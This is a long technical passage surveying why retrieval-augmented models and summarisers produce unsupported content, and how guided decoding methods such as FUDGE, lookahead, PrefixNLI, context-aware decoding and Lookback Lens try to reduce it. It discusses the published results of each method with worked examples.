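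Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models less willing to decline. These are the shares of questions that each model declined to answer:

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this is welcome, because the models also answered more questions correctly. But Gemini had declined every question without retrieval, so adding retrieval led to all of its wrong answers. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident. The prompt must matter too, since a model that declines every question is probably following its instructions very literally.

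Models also made errors when the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question. They sometimes failed to combine facts from different passages or to do the necessary arithmetic, and then usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

#### Distracting passages

Search systems retrieve text that is similar to the query but can be about something else. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case that a different judge had decided, probably because the plaintiff was named William Luther. In law, a passage can also match the question perfectly and still be useless because it comes from another jurisdiction or a later court has overruled it.

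In the news tests by Suzgun and colleagues, the chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. They wrote fluent Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The English pages covered the same subjects with different details.

Retrieving more passages raises the chance of including the right one, but also adds more distracting ones. When Shuster and colleagues increased the number of documents from 5 to 25, the hallucination rate of their best system rose from 7.9% to 19.8%. Another system's rate rose from 17.0% to 21.5%, though with 100 responses each, this smaller increase could be chance. Current models handle long prompts much better than BART did, so this result may not carry over.

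A false premise in the question can also mislead a chatbot. When Suzgun and colleagues altered details in their questions to introduce false premises, chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on the normal questions scored 19% to 70%. The most vulnerable one accepted the false premise 64% of the time, and presumably used it as a search term too.

#### Old knowledge and unread pages

A model may rely on what it learned in training rather than on what it has just retrieved. In one example from Walters and colleagues, a user asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model, Luna, ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

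When Luna used its own web search, it answered from snippets alone 53.6% of the time. To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and the open models the same ten results for each question. Answers from snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For the open models on sports questions, these rates were 20.2% and 2.1%.

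Those figures alone don't prove that reading the page prevents the error, because models may skip the page on different kinds of question. In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers took 50 out-of-date claims about sport and put the right Wikipedia page in the prompt. Gemma 4 had endorsed 14 of the 50 claims when it had to find the page itself, but endorsed none when given the page. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, still endorsed 8 of 49, down from 16.

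To examine the remaining failures, Walters and colleagues translated the models' internal activity into token scores at each layer, the successive stages of calculation. When Qwen3-8B named the wrong club for a footballer, the new club often scored higher than the old one in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it at the end. In Gemma 4, the old club led throughout. The retrieved page influenced both models, but not enough to override what they had learned in training or false claims in the prompt. Context-aware decoding is meant to correct this kind of imbalance by boosting the tokens that the source makes more likely.

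Sometimes the model doesn't search at all. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a test in which *Wired* asked AI platforms about the United States' capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Some gave wildly inaccurate answers, even though the event was widely reported.

### When retrieval makes matters worse

Retrieval is only worth having if it beats the model's own memory. If $c$ is the error rate without retrieval, then retrieval lowers the error rate only when

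$$p > \frac{b-c}{b-a}$$

With the earlier values of 5% for $a$ and 40% for $b$, a model that is wrong 30% of the time unaided benefits from retrieval if the search succeeds for at least 29% of questions. A model that is wrong only 10% of the time needs a success rate of at least 86%. Retrieval is therefore most likely to do harm on well-known facts, because the model is already reliable on them and a poor search result can introduce errors.

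*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that a model was about six percentage points more accurate on questions about well-known subjects without retrieved text than with it. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers from memory, but replied that it didn't have enough information when given retrieved passages that lacked the answer. When the experimenters supplied three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

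The model was following an instruction to answer only from the supplied text. It gave fewer correct answers but invented none, which may suit a hospital but not a quiz app. The same instruction is dangerous if the retrieved text is false, because the model then has no other source to use.

Search can also fail to help when it can't show whether an answer is correct. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) studied requests for "skills", which are add-ons that give AI agents instructions for a task. The prompts told the models to verify each name before recommending it. Even so, the paper reports that 49.4% of the different names from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search were invented, and 51.4% of those from GLM-4.5-Air. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was only 6.5%. A web search can show that a phrase exists somewhere, but not that it names a real skill. Checking the official list would be better.

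### What abstention and citations add

Making a model decline whenever a program classifies the retrieved text as insufficient would also discard correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Some of these questions needed only a yes or no. For others, the text supplied one fact the model lacked, and the model supplied the rest.

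One system decides whether to answer by combining a judgement of whether the retrieved documents contain enough information with the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. A simple statistical model turns these into a risk score, and the system declines to answer when the score is above a chosen limit. This raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models still answered. The limit can be stricter for medical questions than for casual ones. Training models to say "I don't know" worked less well, because they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

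Citations can make errors easier to find, even though they don't prevent them. In Walters and colleagues' tests, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers, but in only 6 of 694 for current ones. A reader who opened the link, or a checker that compared the claim with the full page, would have caught most of the outdated answers.

That only works if readers check the citations, and a citation may discourage them from checking by making an answer seem more trustworthy. Magesh and colleagues also noticed that the Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the system removes citations to overruled cases after writing the text, which would leave the claims most in need of checking without a source.

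The PayPal answer would have passed a check of this kind, because the old article Luna cited from PayPal's own site did name Alex Chriss as chief executive. Catching the error would have required a newer page or a check of the article's date.

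## How can a text checker steer a model while it writes?

FROST intervenes once, after the model has listed its entities, and Herman chooses among finished summaries. A checker can also intervene at every token, through guided decoding, to make the model less likely to choose words that depart from the source. This could stop the model from adding the name in "said spokesman Mark Hill", but the checker has to judge unfinished sentences.

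### Multiplying two probabilities

The basic rule comes from Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, who used it to control rhyme, topic and formality. The same mathematics applies to faithfulness. Let $x$ be the source, $y_{<t}$ the tokens written so far, $y_t$ a candidate for the next token, and $F$ the event that the finished summary is faithful. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, F) = \frac{P(F \mid y_{\le t}, x)\;P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{P(F \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

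The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it drops out when the program rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, F) \propto P(F \mid y_{\le t}, x)\;P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A classifier can serve as the checker. For each possible next token, it estimates the chance that the summary will turn out faithful if that token comes next. This estimate is multiplied by the language model's ordinary probability for the token. The language model needs no retraining.

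Suppose a model summarising the clinic report has written "The leader of the trial was", and the next token can only be "Mark", with a logit of 2.0, or "Dr", with 1.5. The probabilities are 62% and 38%, so greedy decoding would choose "Mark". If the classifier gives "Mark" a 0.1 chance of a faithful ending and "Dr" a 0.9 chance, multiplying the token probabilities by these chances and rescaling cuts "Mark" to about 15%.

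The classifier has to make predictions about text that hasn't been written yet. Yang and Klein trained theirs by cutting each example text at every possible point and giving each piece the label of the whole text. In one test, the system had to complete couplets with a rhyming ten-syllable line. When the first line ended in "fear", it could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" would end the line. The guided model met all the requirements in 44% of couplets. The same model met them in none without guidance, and a model fine-tuned on the task met them in 21%. A summariser also needs to look ahead to avoid writing "said spokesman", because a name has to follow.

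The rule is only as good as the classifier's estimates. Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most probable tokens at each step to save time.

### Why ordinary checkers fail on half a sentence

An ordinary entailment model works poorly as the classifier early in a sentence, because it is trained on complete sentences. "The leader of the trial was" makes no claim, so the source can neither support nor contradict it. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary entailment model on fragments that covered less than about a third of a sentence. The model's F1 score for finding unfaithful fragments was 4.9 out of 100.

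Training a classifier on cut-off texts, as Yang and Klein did, can put the wrong label on harmless fragments. If "The leader of the trial was Mark Hill" is labelled "unfaithful" because the name is invented, the fragment "The leader of the trial" gets that label too. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023) argue in *KCTS* that such labels add noise, because the classifier learns to associate harmless words with errors that came later.

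### Drafting an ending for every candidate

One solution is to give the checker a complete summary after all. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, call their version lookahead. For each likely next token, the model quickly drafts the rest of the summary, and a checker scores the draft against the source. The program then picks the token with the best combined score, throws the drafts away and repeats the process for the next token. The combined score is

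$$f(y_t) = \log P(y_{\le t} \mid x) + w \cdot h(\text{draft}, x)$$

where $h$ is the checker's score and $w$ sets how much it counts. If the draft after "Mark" reads "Mark Hill, a spokesman" and the draft after "Dr" reads "Dr Anna Reed", the checker can easily tell them apart.

Wan and colleagues had people rate 200 summaries per dataset from each method, all written by BART:

| Decoding method | XSum, no factual error (%) | XSum, major error (%) | CNN/DM, no factual error (%) |
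|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32.0 | 55.0 | 81.5 |
| Greedy | 45.0 | 43.0 | 92.5 |
| Beam search | 43.5 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Beam search, then choose by checker scores | 49.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5 | 31.5 | 98.5 |

The gain of 13 percentage points on XSum is too large to be due to chance. On CNN/DM, summaries written with beam search needed almost no correction. The table also shows that random sampling makes summaries much less faithful, so switching it off is an easy first step.

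A summariser can become more faithful by copying more of its source. Wan and colleagues checked for this on the XSum summaries. Faithfulness rose by 30% in relative terms, while a measure of how freely the summaries reworded the source fell by 7%. Raters also found the lookahead summaries the most informative.

Lookahead is slow because a 30-token summary with five candidates per step needs up to 150 drafts. In one comparison, lookahead took 3 seconds per summary, while greedy decoding took 0.39. To avoid this delay, Wan and colleagues trained a new model on summaries written with lookahead. With greedy decoding, the new model took 0.49 seconds per summary and kept more than half of lookahead's improvement on one automatic measure of errors.

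#### Using an entailment model to score the drafts

Wan and colleagues scored drafts by how closely their words matched words in the source. Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, instead used an entailment model and took a weighted average of its score and the token's probability. The drafts often ended the same way whatever the candidate was, which made them useless for comparing candidates, so Sridhar and Visser directed the model's attention to the parts of the source most similar to what it had already written.

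In one example, BART summarised an article about a crash that killed a 78-year-old man. All five of its candidate summaries stated that the tennis player Venus Williams had died. With the entailment score included, all five correctly identified the man, not Williams, as the person who died.

Average results were much less striking. Four people rated 50 summaries for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and the mean rose from 3.37 with ordinary beam search to 3.48. On CNN/DM, three of the four automatic checkers gave the new summaries clearly lower scores. Sridhar and Visser attribute this to the checkers' bias towards summaries that copy from the source. That is plausible given what others have found about these checkers, but a gain of 0.11 on 50 summaries is not strong evidence of improvement either.

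A more basic flaw of drafting is that it can make a word less likely because of an error the model hasn't yet made and could still avoid. For example, the draft after "Dr" might read "Dr Anna Reed, who treated 90 patients". The checker would give this draft a low score, which would lower the probability of "Dr".

### Searching ahead and backing up

Choi and colleagues replaced the single draft with a tree search of the kind that programs use to play Go. Each branch is a possible continuation. The program repeats these steps a fixed number of times before it commits to a token:

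1. It follows the most promising branch to its end. A branch is promising if it has scored well so far, or if the model considers its tokens probable but the search has rarely tried them.
2. It adds the model's most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. A detector scores the new text for support.
4. The program passes this score back to every earlier token on the branch and updates their averages.

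The token that the search has visited most often becomes the next word.

The detector learns where a hallucination starts. Its training labels are 1 for every token up to the first invented one and 0 for every token after it, so a harmless opening is still labeled 1. To make examples, Choi and colleagues cut a reference summary at a random point, swapped in a different source and had a language model continue the summary at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. They treated the continuation as invented.

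The full system raised a trained checker's score for CNN/DM summaries by Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 64.6 to 85.4. FUDGE's method reached 71.4. Combining the new detector with FUDGE's simple multiplication reached 85.1, so nearly all of the gain over FUDGE came from the detector rather than the compute-heavy search.

Three people, two of whom had helped write the paper, also rated 50 summaries on a scale from 1 to 3. Their rating for how well the source supported the summaries rose from 2.60 to 2.97, just above ChatGPT's 2.93. The guided summaries scored lower than ChatGPT's on completeness, at 2.40 against 2.88.

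#### Backtracking when the model is unsure

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023) use no trained classifier in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*. Their method, CoBa, relies on the finding that, in the annotated XSum summaries of Maynez and colleagues, the first token of a hallucination had an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for supported tokens.

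CoBa therefore rejects any token with a probability below 0.2 and tries another. If none qualifies, it deletes the previous token and tries a different one in its place. In the clinic summary, the model might write "said spokesman" and then assign "Mark", "John" and "Peter" probabilities of around 0.1 each. CoBa would delete "spokesman", then perhaps "said", until it found a continuation with a higher probability. If the search runs too long, which happened in fewer than 3% of cases, CoBa falls back on greedy decoding.

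This fails when the model gives a high probability to an invented name. In the earlier decoding example, "Mark" had a probability of 0.67 and would pass. A second version, CoBa-d, also rejects tokens whose meaning is far from every token in the source, which should catch "Mark" but would also reject "England". In one published case, it changed "Scunthorpe United" to "Scunthorpe" because the article used only the short name.

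With Flan-T5-XL on XSum, CoBa-d raised the AlignScore from 0.723 to 0.791. Lookahead reached 0.767 and took more than ten times as long. With LLaMA, which made fewer errors to begin with, CoBa-d raised the score only from 0.798 to 0.805. These scores all come from automatic checkers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier method, PINOCCHIO, is very similar to theirs. In Sridhar and Visser's human test, PINOCCHIO's summaries scored 3.21, below the 3.37 for ordinary beam search.

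### PrefixNLI: checking the fragment itself

Harary and colleagues went back to scoring the unfinished text directly, which required them to define when a source supports a fragment. Under their definition, the source entails a prefix (the text from the start up to some token) if at least one sensible completion produces a text that the source entails.

"The leader of the trial was" passes because "Dr Anna Reed" would complete it correctly. "The leader of the trial was Mark" fails, and so does "The clinic treated 40 patients, said spokesman", because the report doesn't mention a spokesman.

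A PrefixNLI checker passes the fragment "Nine patients dropped out, according to" because it could end with "the report". It can detect an invented name only once the model writes the next token. FUDGE's classifier, by contrast, should give the fragment a low score if the model would nearly always go on to invent a person.

#### Training data

To label prefixes, Harary and colleagues need to know where the first error in a summary begins and ends. If the marked words are "said spokesman Mark Hill", every prefix that stops before "said" counts as supported, and every prefix that includes the whole phrase counts as unsupported. They leave out prefixes that stop inside the phrase because the correct label is uncertain. This is a gap, because the checker must judge fragments like "said spokesman Mark" during decoding.

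The training summaries came from two sources. Some were unfaithful summaries from TrueTeacher, in which GPT-4 marked the first unsupported words. For the others, an OpenAI model wrote new summaries, each with one subtle error. The prompts asked for four kinds:

- an unstated but plausible inference
- a small change to a detail such as a date or count (a "120-member parliament" became a "170-member parliament")
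- an emotional or symbolic interpretation that the source doesn't support
- several facts merged into a wrong generalisation

Harary and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters as an ordinary entailment checker, MiniTrue. They then trained its last layer on the prefixes to produce MiniTruePrefixes. These are the F1 scores for finding unsupported prefixes in two test sets:

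| Checker | SummEdits prefixes | RAGTruth prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| MiniTrue | 69.8 | 27.5 |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 72.9 | 33.3 |
| MiniTruePrefixes | 78.1 | 47.6 |

Half of the SummEdits prefixes are unsupported, so a checker that flagged every prefix would score 67, and MiniTrue scores barely higher. About 8% of the RAGTruth prefixes are unsupported, so flagging every prefix would score 14. MiniTrue's 47.6 is clearly better than that but still far from reliable. Some of its apparent false alarms may be correct, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors.

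In one case, the source described a man whose US Army enlistment ended before basic training. MiniTruePrefixes correctly rejected "A US Army veteran has been arrested", but the two other checkers accepted it. Harary and colleagues also examined 30 unsupported prefixes that MiniTruePrefixes had accepted. Only one was too short or ambiguous to judge, while ten shared a lot of wording with the source. Such overlap had also misled entailment models in 2019.

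#### The penalty

At each step, the program takes the model's most probable next tokens, up to 20 of them, and MiniTruePrefixes scores the text with each one added. Let $\ell_i$ be the logit of candidate $i$ and $p_i$ the checker's probability that the source supports the extended text. If $p_i$ is below 0.5, the program changes the logit:

$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i + \lambda \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

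The logarithm is negative whenever $p_i$ is below 0.5, so it acts as a penalty. The penalty is close to zero at 0.49 and grows as support falls. Tokens at 0.5 or above keep their original logits.

In the earlier example, "Mark" has a logit of 2.0 and $p = 0.1$, and "Dr" has 1.5 and $p = 0.9$. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for "Mark" is $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2, which lowers its logit to −0.2. "Dr" stays at 1.5. The probability of "Mark" drops from 62% to about 15%.

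That matches the result of FUDGE's multiplication, but only because 0.1 and 0.9 add up to 1. If the scores were 0.6 and 0.9, FUDGE would still shift probability towards the second token, while this rule would change nothing. Harary and colleagues found that a much harsher setting, $\lambda = 5$, worked best. It makes the penalty about −11 and leaves "Mark" with a probability of roughly 1 in 36,000.

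Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an equal penalty on every candidate doesn't change their probabilities. If the model has already written "said spokesman" and the checker scores "Mark", "John" and "Peter" at 0.1 each, their probabilities stay the same. CoBa can go back and delete "spokesman", but this method can recover only if beam search has kept another partial summary without that word.

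The program doesn't reward well-supported tokens because doing so visibly damaged the writing. In tests on 500 articles per dataset, adjusting every candidate token's logit up or down raised the share of supported sentences on CNN/DM from 80.7% to 87.9% but lowered the ROUGE score.

#### Results

Harary and colleagues tested 2,500 articles from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of summary sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B judged to be supported, and how many times longer guided decoding took:

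| Model writing the summary | XSum, ordinary | XSum, guided | CNN/DM, ordinary | CNN/DM, guided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 66.7 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 | 2.8–2.9× |
| Llama, 3 billion | 76.2 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 1.6–1.8× |
| Llama, 8 billion | 81.5 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 1.4× |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 68.3 | 76.1 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 2.5–2.7× |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 85.2 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 90.3 | 1.4× |

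The gains in percentage points are smaller for larger models, partly because those models have fewer errors to remove. Guidance removed 23% to 30% of the sentences judged unsupported in every Llama and small OLMo test, and 16% to 20% for the larger OLMo model. Checking adds proportionally less time for larger models because the checker stays the same size. The checker also reads the source only once and stores the result, so it processes just one more token for each candidate.

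Prefix training was essential. Guiding the 8-billion-parameter model with MiniTrue lowered its XSum score from 81.5% to 79.7%. With the 1-billion-parameter model, lookahead scored 70.9% on XSum, compared with 74.8% for the prefix method, and took 24 times as long.

The grader, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, is a weak point because it is an entailment checker, like the guide. It is a different and larger model, but the two may make similar mistakes, and if they do, steering with one will tend to inflate the other's scores. Harary and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4.1 rate 1,000 summaries per dataset from 1 to 5. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4.1's rating rose from 3.63 to 3.84 on XSum, but only from 3.87 to 3.90 on CNN/DM, which could be chance. For the smallest Llama model, the rating on XSum rose much more, from 2.53 to 3.13.

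The choice of grader also affects the claim that a guided 3-billion-parameter model can match an unguided 8-billion-parameter model while using half the memory. On XSum, the smaller model scored slightly higher with the entailment checker (82.4% to 81.5%) but slightly lower with GPT-4.1 (3.59 to 3.63). On CNN/DM, it scored lower with both.

No human ratings settle whether the guided summaries are more accurate, and one published example shows why such ratings would help. An article reports that the footballer Pidgeley "had been playing" for Leatherhead, discusses Forest Green's league position, and adds that he could make his "Rovers debut" on Friday. Most readers would infer that he had just joined Forest Green Rovers. The unguided summary said he currently plays for Forest Green, which Harary and colleagues count as a hallucination. The guided summary leaves this out and calls him a "Leatherhead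 player", which is probably out of date.

### Steering without a checker

#### Context-aware decoding

Cao and colleagues looked for false additions by comparing an entity's probability with and without the source. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, make a similar comparison for every token as the model writes, and use it to adjust the logits. This is context-aware decoding. Let $z_c$ be a token's logit when the source is in the prompt and $z_0$ its logit when the source is missing. The new logit is

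$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_c - \alpha\,z_0$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding, and larger values boost tokens that the source makes more likely. Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ for summaries. Suppose the only candidates are "Mark", which has a logit of 2.0 with or without the report, and "Dr", which has 1.5 with it and 0 without it. At $\alpha = 0.5$, "Mark" stays at 2.0 and "Dr" rises to 2.25, so the probability of "Mark" falls from 62% to 44%.

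In one XSum example, an article about an Irish actor's death gave only his surname, Lally. Ordinary decoding produced the name "Pat Lally" and an age of 82, but neither the first name nor the age was in the article. Context-aware decoding produced "Actor Lally, best known for Glenroe and Ballykissangel", using details from the article.

Scores from FactKB, a trained checker, rose for all eight models that Shi and colleagues tested. For LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, they rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DM and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, repeated the experiment with a partly different set of eight models and found higher FactKB scores for six on CNN/DM and all eight on XSum. The method also helped seven models on summaries of debates and five on answers to biomedical questions. Running the model twice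 raised the time per token from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds.

The method cannot detect whether the source supports a statement. It favours any token that the source makes more likely, so it may make "The clinic treated nine patients" more likely because "nine" is in the report.

#### How much of the gain comes from undoing randomness?

Liu and colleagues got less favourable results in the CoBa study. These are AlignScores for Flan-T5-XL, where higher is better:

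| Dataset | Greedy | Greedy, context-aware | Sampling | Sampling, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 0.765 | 0.746 | 0.636 | 0.694 |
| XSum | 0.723 | 0.694 | 0.545 | 0.621 |
| CNN/DM | 0.840 | 0.828 | 0.706 | 0.777 |

Context-aware decoding improved results with sampling but worsened them with greedy decoding. Sampling with context-aware decoding never did as well as greedy decoding alone. Shi and colleagues used sampling for their summaries, as did Xu.

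The formula suggests that some of the reported gain may have nothing to do with the source. If removing the source leaves all candidates about equally likely, subtracting $\alpha z_0$ changes almost nothing, and the main effect is to multiply every logit by $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that is the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67. Comparing the method with ordinary sampling at a lower temperature would show how much of the gain depends on the source.

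Sampling also makes the comparison in *PrefixNLI* harder to interpret. On XSum with the smallest Llama model, context-aware decoding scored 70.1% and the prefix method scored 74.8%, but context-aware decoding used sampling while the prefix method used beam search. The *PrefixNLI* implementation of context-aware decoding was probably inefficient too, since it took more than seven times as long as ordinary decoding, whereas Xu measured less than twice as long.

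#### Overwriting right answers

In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) tested newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on short factual questions. They found that context-aware decoding can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In one example, the question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model knew the answer, Michael Gambon, and the supplied passage also named him, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

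The formula can make the model follow the passage because it penalises words the model would favour without it. Suppose "Gambon" has a logit of 5 with or without the passage, and the passage's mention of the first actor raises "Harris" from 1 to 4. Ordinary decoding still picks "Gambon". With $\alpha = 0.5$, "Gambon" stays at 5 and "Harris" rises to 5.5, which makes "Harris" the top choice.

Tao and Agrawal address this by applying the formula only when it seems necessary. If the model is confident without the passage and the passage hardly changes its probabilities, the program uses the logits computed without the passage. Otherwise it uses the logits computed with the passage, and applies a contrasting formula only if the model is still uncertain. Ignoring the source requires more care for summaries than for quiz questions, since a fact the model learned in training may be missing from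 the document.

*SARA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the formula at every token, using a small network to set the weights for the full source, its key sentences and the model's prior knowledge. FactKB scores were usually a little higher than with a fixed $\alpha$, but training had rewarded the network for raising them, so this isn't an independent test. The more informative result is that the fixed formula raised FactKB scores for all four models on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to news.

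#### CPMI: intervening only when the model is unsure

van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, had already combined the two ideas of comparing probabilities and acting only under uncertainty. Their method, CPMI, measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\log p(y \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Entropy is 0 if one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. Three equally likely names give an entropy of 1.1. In annotated XSum summaries, BART's average entropy was 3.1 at the first token of a hallucination and 2.4 at supported tokens. The score for a candidate is

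$$\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[H \ge \tau]\,\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The bracket equals 1 when entropy reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Below the threshold, the program decodes as usual. At or above it, the program subtracts a penalty for tokens that are likely regardless of what the source contains. The probabilities used for the penalty come from a separate language model without access to the source, whereas context-aware decoding uses the same model to compute probabilities with and without the source.

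The effect on finished summaries was small. With BART, one automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the measure that improved because its model was trained on XSum, but they had no human ratings to confirm it. High entropy also has harmless causes, such as several good ways to word the same fact.

### Which models can a checker steer?

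Except for Wan and colleagues' retrained model, every method here needs the model's logits or probabilities during decoding, and many commercial services don't provide enough of them. Tao and Agrawal could measure how supplied text changed GPT-5.2's answers but could not apply any of the steering methods to it. The company that runs a model could build in a steering method, but customers who want to add one themselves would have to switch to a model they can run.

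The evidence on summaries comes from fairly small models. The largest that Harary and colleagues steered has 8 billion parameters, and their checker, MiniTruePrefixes, has 1 billion. A small checker can therefore help a model eight times its size, but it may miss the subtler errors of a much stronger model. Its false alarms would also do more harm there, because more of the model's original choices would be right. The training data and tests were in English, and all the steered summaries were of news articles. MiniTruePrefixes was trained on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens, so a long contract or a set of medical records would be very different from its training data.

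## Can a model's internal signals reveal an invention in time to stop it?

A model's internal signals can sometimes reveal an invention in time to stop it, but a checker that reads the text has so far been at least as good at steering a model away from unsupported content in summaries. Internal signals take little extra computation to check. A language model computes many numbers for every token it writes, and some of them may indicate that it has stopped relying on the source. A program can read these numbers as the model writes, so a second model doesn't have to process the source again.

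Researchers have mainly used two kinds of signal, attention weights and hidden states. Attention weights show how heavily the model draws on each earlier token at a given step. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that represent a token inside the model, and researchers read them with a small classifier called a probe.

### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that a model is more likely to invent content when it attends to its own writing instead of the source. A model has hundreds of attention heads, and at every step each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. Suppose the source has $N$ tokens, the model has written $t-1$ tokens so far, and a head gives token $i$ the weight $\alpha_i$. The head's average weights on the source and on the new text are

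$$A_{\text{source}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1}\alpha_j$$

and its lookback ratio is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{source}}}{A_{\text{source}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

If the source has 20 tokens and the summary so far has ten, a head that puts 60% of its weight on the source gives an average of 0.03 to each source token and 0.04 to each summary token. The ratio is then 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.04), or 0.43. If the head puts only 20% on the source when the model writes "Mark", the ratio drops to 0.11. Because the averages are per token, the ratio also depends on the length of the source. With a 500-token article and the same ten summary tokens, a head that puts 60% of its weight on the source has a ratio of only 0.03.

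The version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has 1,024 heads, so each step produces a list of 1,024 ratios. To judge a passage, the method averages the lists for all its tokens into one list $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$. A linear classifier then gives the probability that the source supports the passage:

$$P(\text{supported}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\bar{\mathbf{v}} + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $b$ is a constant, and $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight per head. Some of these weights are negative, so for those heads, more attention to the model's own text goes with *better* support. Chuang and colleagues suspect that these heads keep the text consistent with itself. A classifier worked well only with both positively and negatively weighted heads.

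The training data came from Llama 2, which summarised 1,000 CNN/DM articles and answered 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported words. It found no errors in 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's verdict on 68 of 70 summaries, but they could see the verdict as they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree.

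#### Detection

The table shows how well several detectors found unsupported content in the summaries. The hidden-state classifier, the small entailment model and Lookback Lens were all trained only on the question-answering data. The figures are AUROCs as percentages, so 50 is chance.

| Detector | Passages already marked out | Every window of eight tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 85.3 | 66.1 |
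| Classifier on hidden states (layer 28 of 32) | 83.6 | 57.7 |
| Early version of Vectara's HHEM | 76.6 | 57.1 |
| Small entailment model trained on the same data | 55.1 | 53.0 |

In the first column, GPT-4o had already marked where each error began and ended, so the detector only had to identify which passages were bad. Those boundaries aren't available while a model is still writing. The second column is closer to real use. It counts a window as bad if it overlaps any error, so a bad window may contain seven good tokens and one invented one. An AUROC of 66.1 is a weak basis for deciding whether to stop a model.

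A classifier using hidden states did better than Lookback Lens, which uses attention ratios, when tested on the kind of task it had trained on. On windows of answers to questions, the classifier using layer 28 scored 97.3 and Lookback Lens scored 87.1. Hidden states carry much more information than attention ratios, but the hidden-state classifier seems to have learned details of one task that didn't help on another.

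#### Choosing among eight continuations

FUDGE and similar methods change the probabilities of single tokens, but attention can't be used that way. The model computes its attention weights before it picks the next token, so "Mark" and "Dr" would get the same score. Lookback Lens therefore compares longer pieces of text:

1. The model samples eight possible continuations, each eight tokens long.
2. The program averages the lookback ratios over each continuation.
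3. The classifier scores all eight, and the program keeps the best.
4. The process repeats from there until the summary is complete.

Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on the CNN/DM summaries and tested the method on 1,000 XSum articles, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran the same procedure with other classifiers choosing the continuation. These are the percentages of summaries without unsupported content:

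| What chose the continuation | 4 tokens at a time | 8 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 53.2 | 58.6 | 57.7 |
| Early HHEM | 57.3 | 59.0 | 62.1 |
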